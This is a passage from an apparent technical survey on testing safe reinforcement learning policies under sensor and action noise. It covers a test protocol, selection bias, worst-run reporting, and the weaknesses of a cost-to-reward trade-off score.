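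Resistance to one kind of noise is weak evidence of resistance to another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies trained without noise and found that they lost more performance as the standard deviation of action or sensor noise rose from 0.10 to 0.15. Some methods maintained their performance under increasing changes of one kind but did much worse under another. The paper concludes that anyone claiming robustness should state which part of the system changed and which changes were tested.

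Training at several noise levels is another option. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a controller to balance a pole while gravity varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2 (about 5% or 20% of normal gravity), and reports successful learning at both levels. This shows the algorithm can adapt to stronger noise when that noise is present during training.

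*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) considers a robot that does not know in advance how noisy its environment is. In its grid world, the best policy takes a short route between unsafe cells when the noise is low. Any policy that meets the cost limit at the highest noise level, 0.5, also meets it at every lower level, so the robot can start with such a policy and take more direct routes later. In tests on ten randomly chosen noise levels, this approach lost about half as much reward as the best alternative.

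The test should include less noise than expected as well as more. A controller tuned for wheels that often slip may drive them harder to compensate, and then overshoot on a dry floor.

### A test protocol

These results suggest a procedure that works for most of the methods described so far:

1. Before testing, write down the length of a run, the range of starting states and the highest acceptable violation probability.
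2. Train several policies at each of several safety limits and noise levels, with different random seeds.
3. Use one set of runs to choose between versions of a policy and a fresh set to measure the chosen one.
4. Test each chosen policy under the expected noise, under weaker and stronger noise, and under noise with a different distribution.
5. For each policy, report the share of whole runs with a violation, its upper confidence limit, the cost of the worst runs and the rate of task success.
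6. Plot reward against violation probability, with one curve for each noise level.

The third step matters because a policy chosen for its good test record may just have been lucky. Suppose 20 policies each have a 3% chance of a violation per run, and each completes 100 runs. There is a 62% chance that at least one finishes without a violation, which would seem to justify picking it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by testing policies again after selection. It picks one version from each of ten training runs using ten-episode evaluations, then tests each pick on 1,000 episodes. It reports the share of safe episodes among all 10,000, the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst training run.

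Safety results should include the worst training run as well as the average, which can hide a dangerous policy. If 99.9% of the 10,000 episodes are safe, all ten policies may fail once in a thousand episodes, or nine may never fail and the tenth may fail once in a hundred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results, for comparisons with few seeds. This is sensible for reward, but for safety it would discard the one dangerous policy. Ten good training runs also do not prove that the training is reliable, since at 95% confidence up to 26% of further runs could still produce a bad policy.

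The fourth step can reveal hidden assumptions. In the table, the robot keeps its 0.37 m margin, which was designed for a 1% violation probability, and only the error in its sideways position changes.

| Error in the test | Violation probability per run |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.1 m, as designed | 1% |
| Gaussian, 0.1 m, plus a constant 5 cm towards the pillar | 6% |
| Gaussian, 0.12 m | 9% |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom, same standard deviation | 32% |
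| Gaussian, 0.2 m | 96% |

A 20% error in the estimated noise makes the robot nine times as likely to crash. The heavy-tailed noise has the same standard deviation as the original, so a designer who measured only that would not notice the difference.

Stronger noise also reduces the number of runs needed to compare policies. Two robots with violation probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01% under normal noise are hard to tell apart without several thousand runs. With the noise doubled, they crash in 81% and 58% of runs, and 100 runs each are usually enough to show which keeps the larger margin. The order could be different for policies that behave differently under strong noise, so this test can rank candidates but cannot replace a measurement under the expected conditions.

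Testing a range of safety limits shows where a stricter limit stops helping. When Pan and colleagues raised the required success probability above about 0.8, performance got much worse and safety hardly improved.

### Scoring the trade-off

The whole curve can be reduced to one score. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) divides the percentage by which a method lowers cost by the percentage by which it lowers reward, both relative to a policy trained without constraints. A score of 2 means that cost fell by 2% for every 1% of reward lost.

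The paper that introduces SafeQIL uses this score to compare methods that learn safe behaviour from 40 human demonstrations and never observe the costs. On a navigation task, SafeQIL scored best, at 0.38. It reduced the cost from 49 to 34 and the reward from 27.5 to 5.3. A policy that gives up 81% of the reward and keeps 70% of the cost is hard to recommend for any real use. The human demonstrators earned a reward of 11.4 with no cost.

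The score also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every episode on this task earned an extra 100 points, the policies would behave the same way, but SafeQIL's score would rise from 0.38 to 1.74. A baseline reward near zero also distorts the score. On a task where a car pushes a box, the baseline earned 1.5, so a method with a reward of −9.05 lost 703% of the baseline's reward. If a method lowers cost without losing any reward, the score is undefined because its denominator is zero.

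Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate a "robust" version, which adds one standard deviation to the mean cost and subtracts one from the mean reward. On a task where a car presses buttons, this reversed the order of the two best methods, with SafeQIL falling from 0.64 to 0.39 and the other from 0.68 to 0.34. The adjustment rightly penalises unreliable training, but each standard deviation comes from only three training runs, too few to estimate it well.

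A policy can have a high score and still not be safe enough. In the pillar example with the smaller noise, going from a 10% to a 1% violation probability removes 90% of the collisions and loses 20% of the reward, which gives a score of 4.6. Going from 10% to 0.1% has a score of only 2.7, because avoiding the last collisions loses the most reward per collision. If the application requires 0.1%, the 1% policy is not safe enough, despite its higher score.

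A more helpful measure is the reward lost per avoided collision. Over 1,000 runs, lowering the violation probability from 10% to 1% prevents 90 collisions and loses about 20,000 points, or 220 points per collision. The next step, to 0.1%, loses about 1,900 points per collision, and the one after that about 17,000. The Lagrange multiplier measures the same rate during training. If a collision does damage worth 5,000 points, the designer should choose the margin of 0.43 m over the other three in the table. If there is also a legal or contractual limit on the violation probability, the designer should first rule out every policy whose upper confidence limit exceeds it, then compare only the rest in this way.
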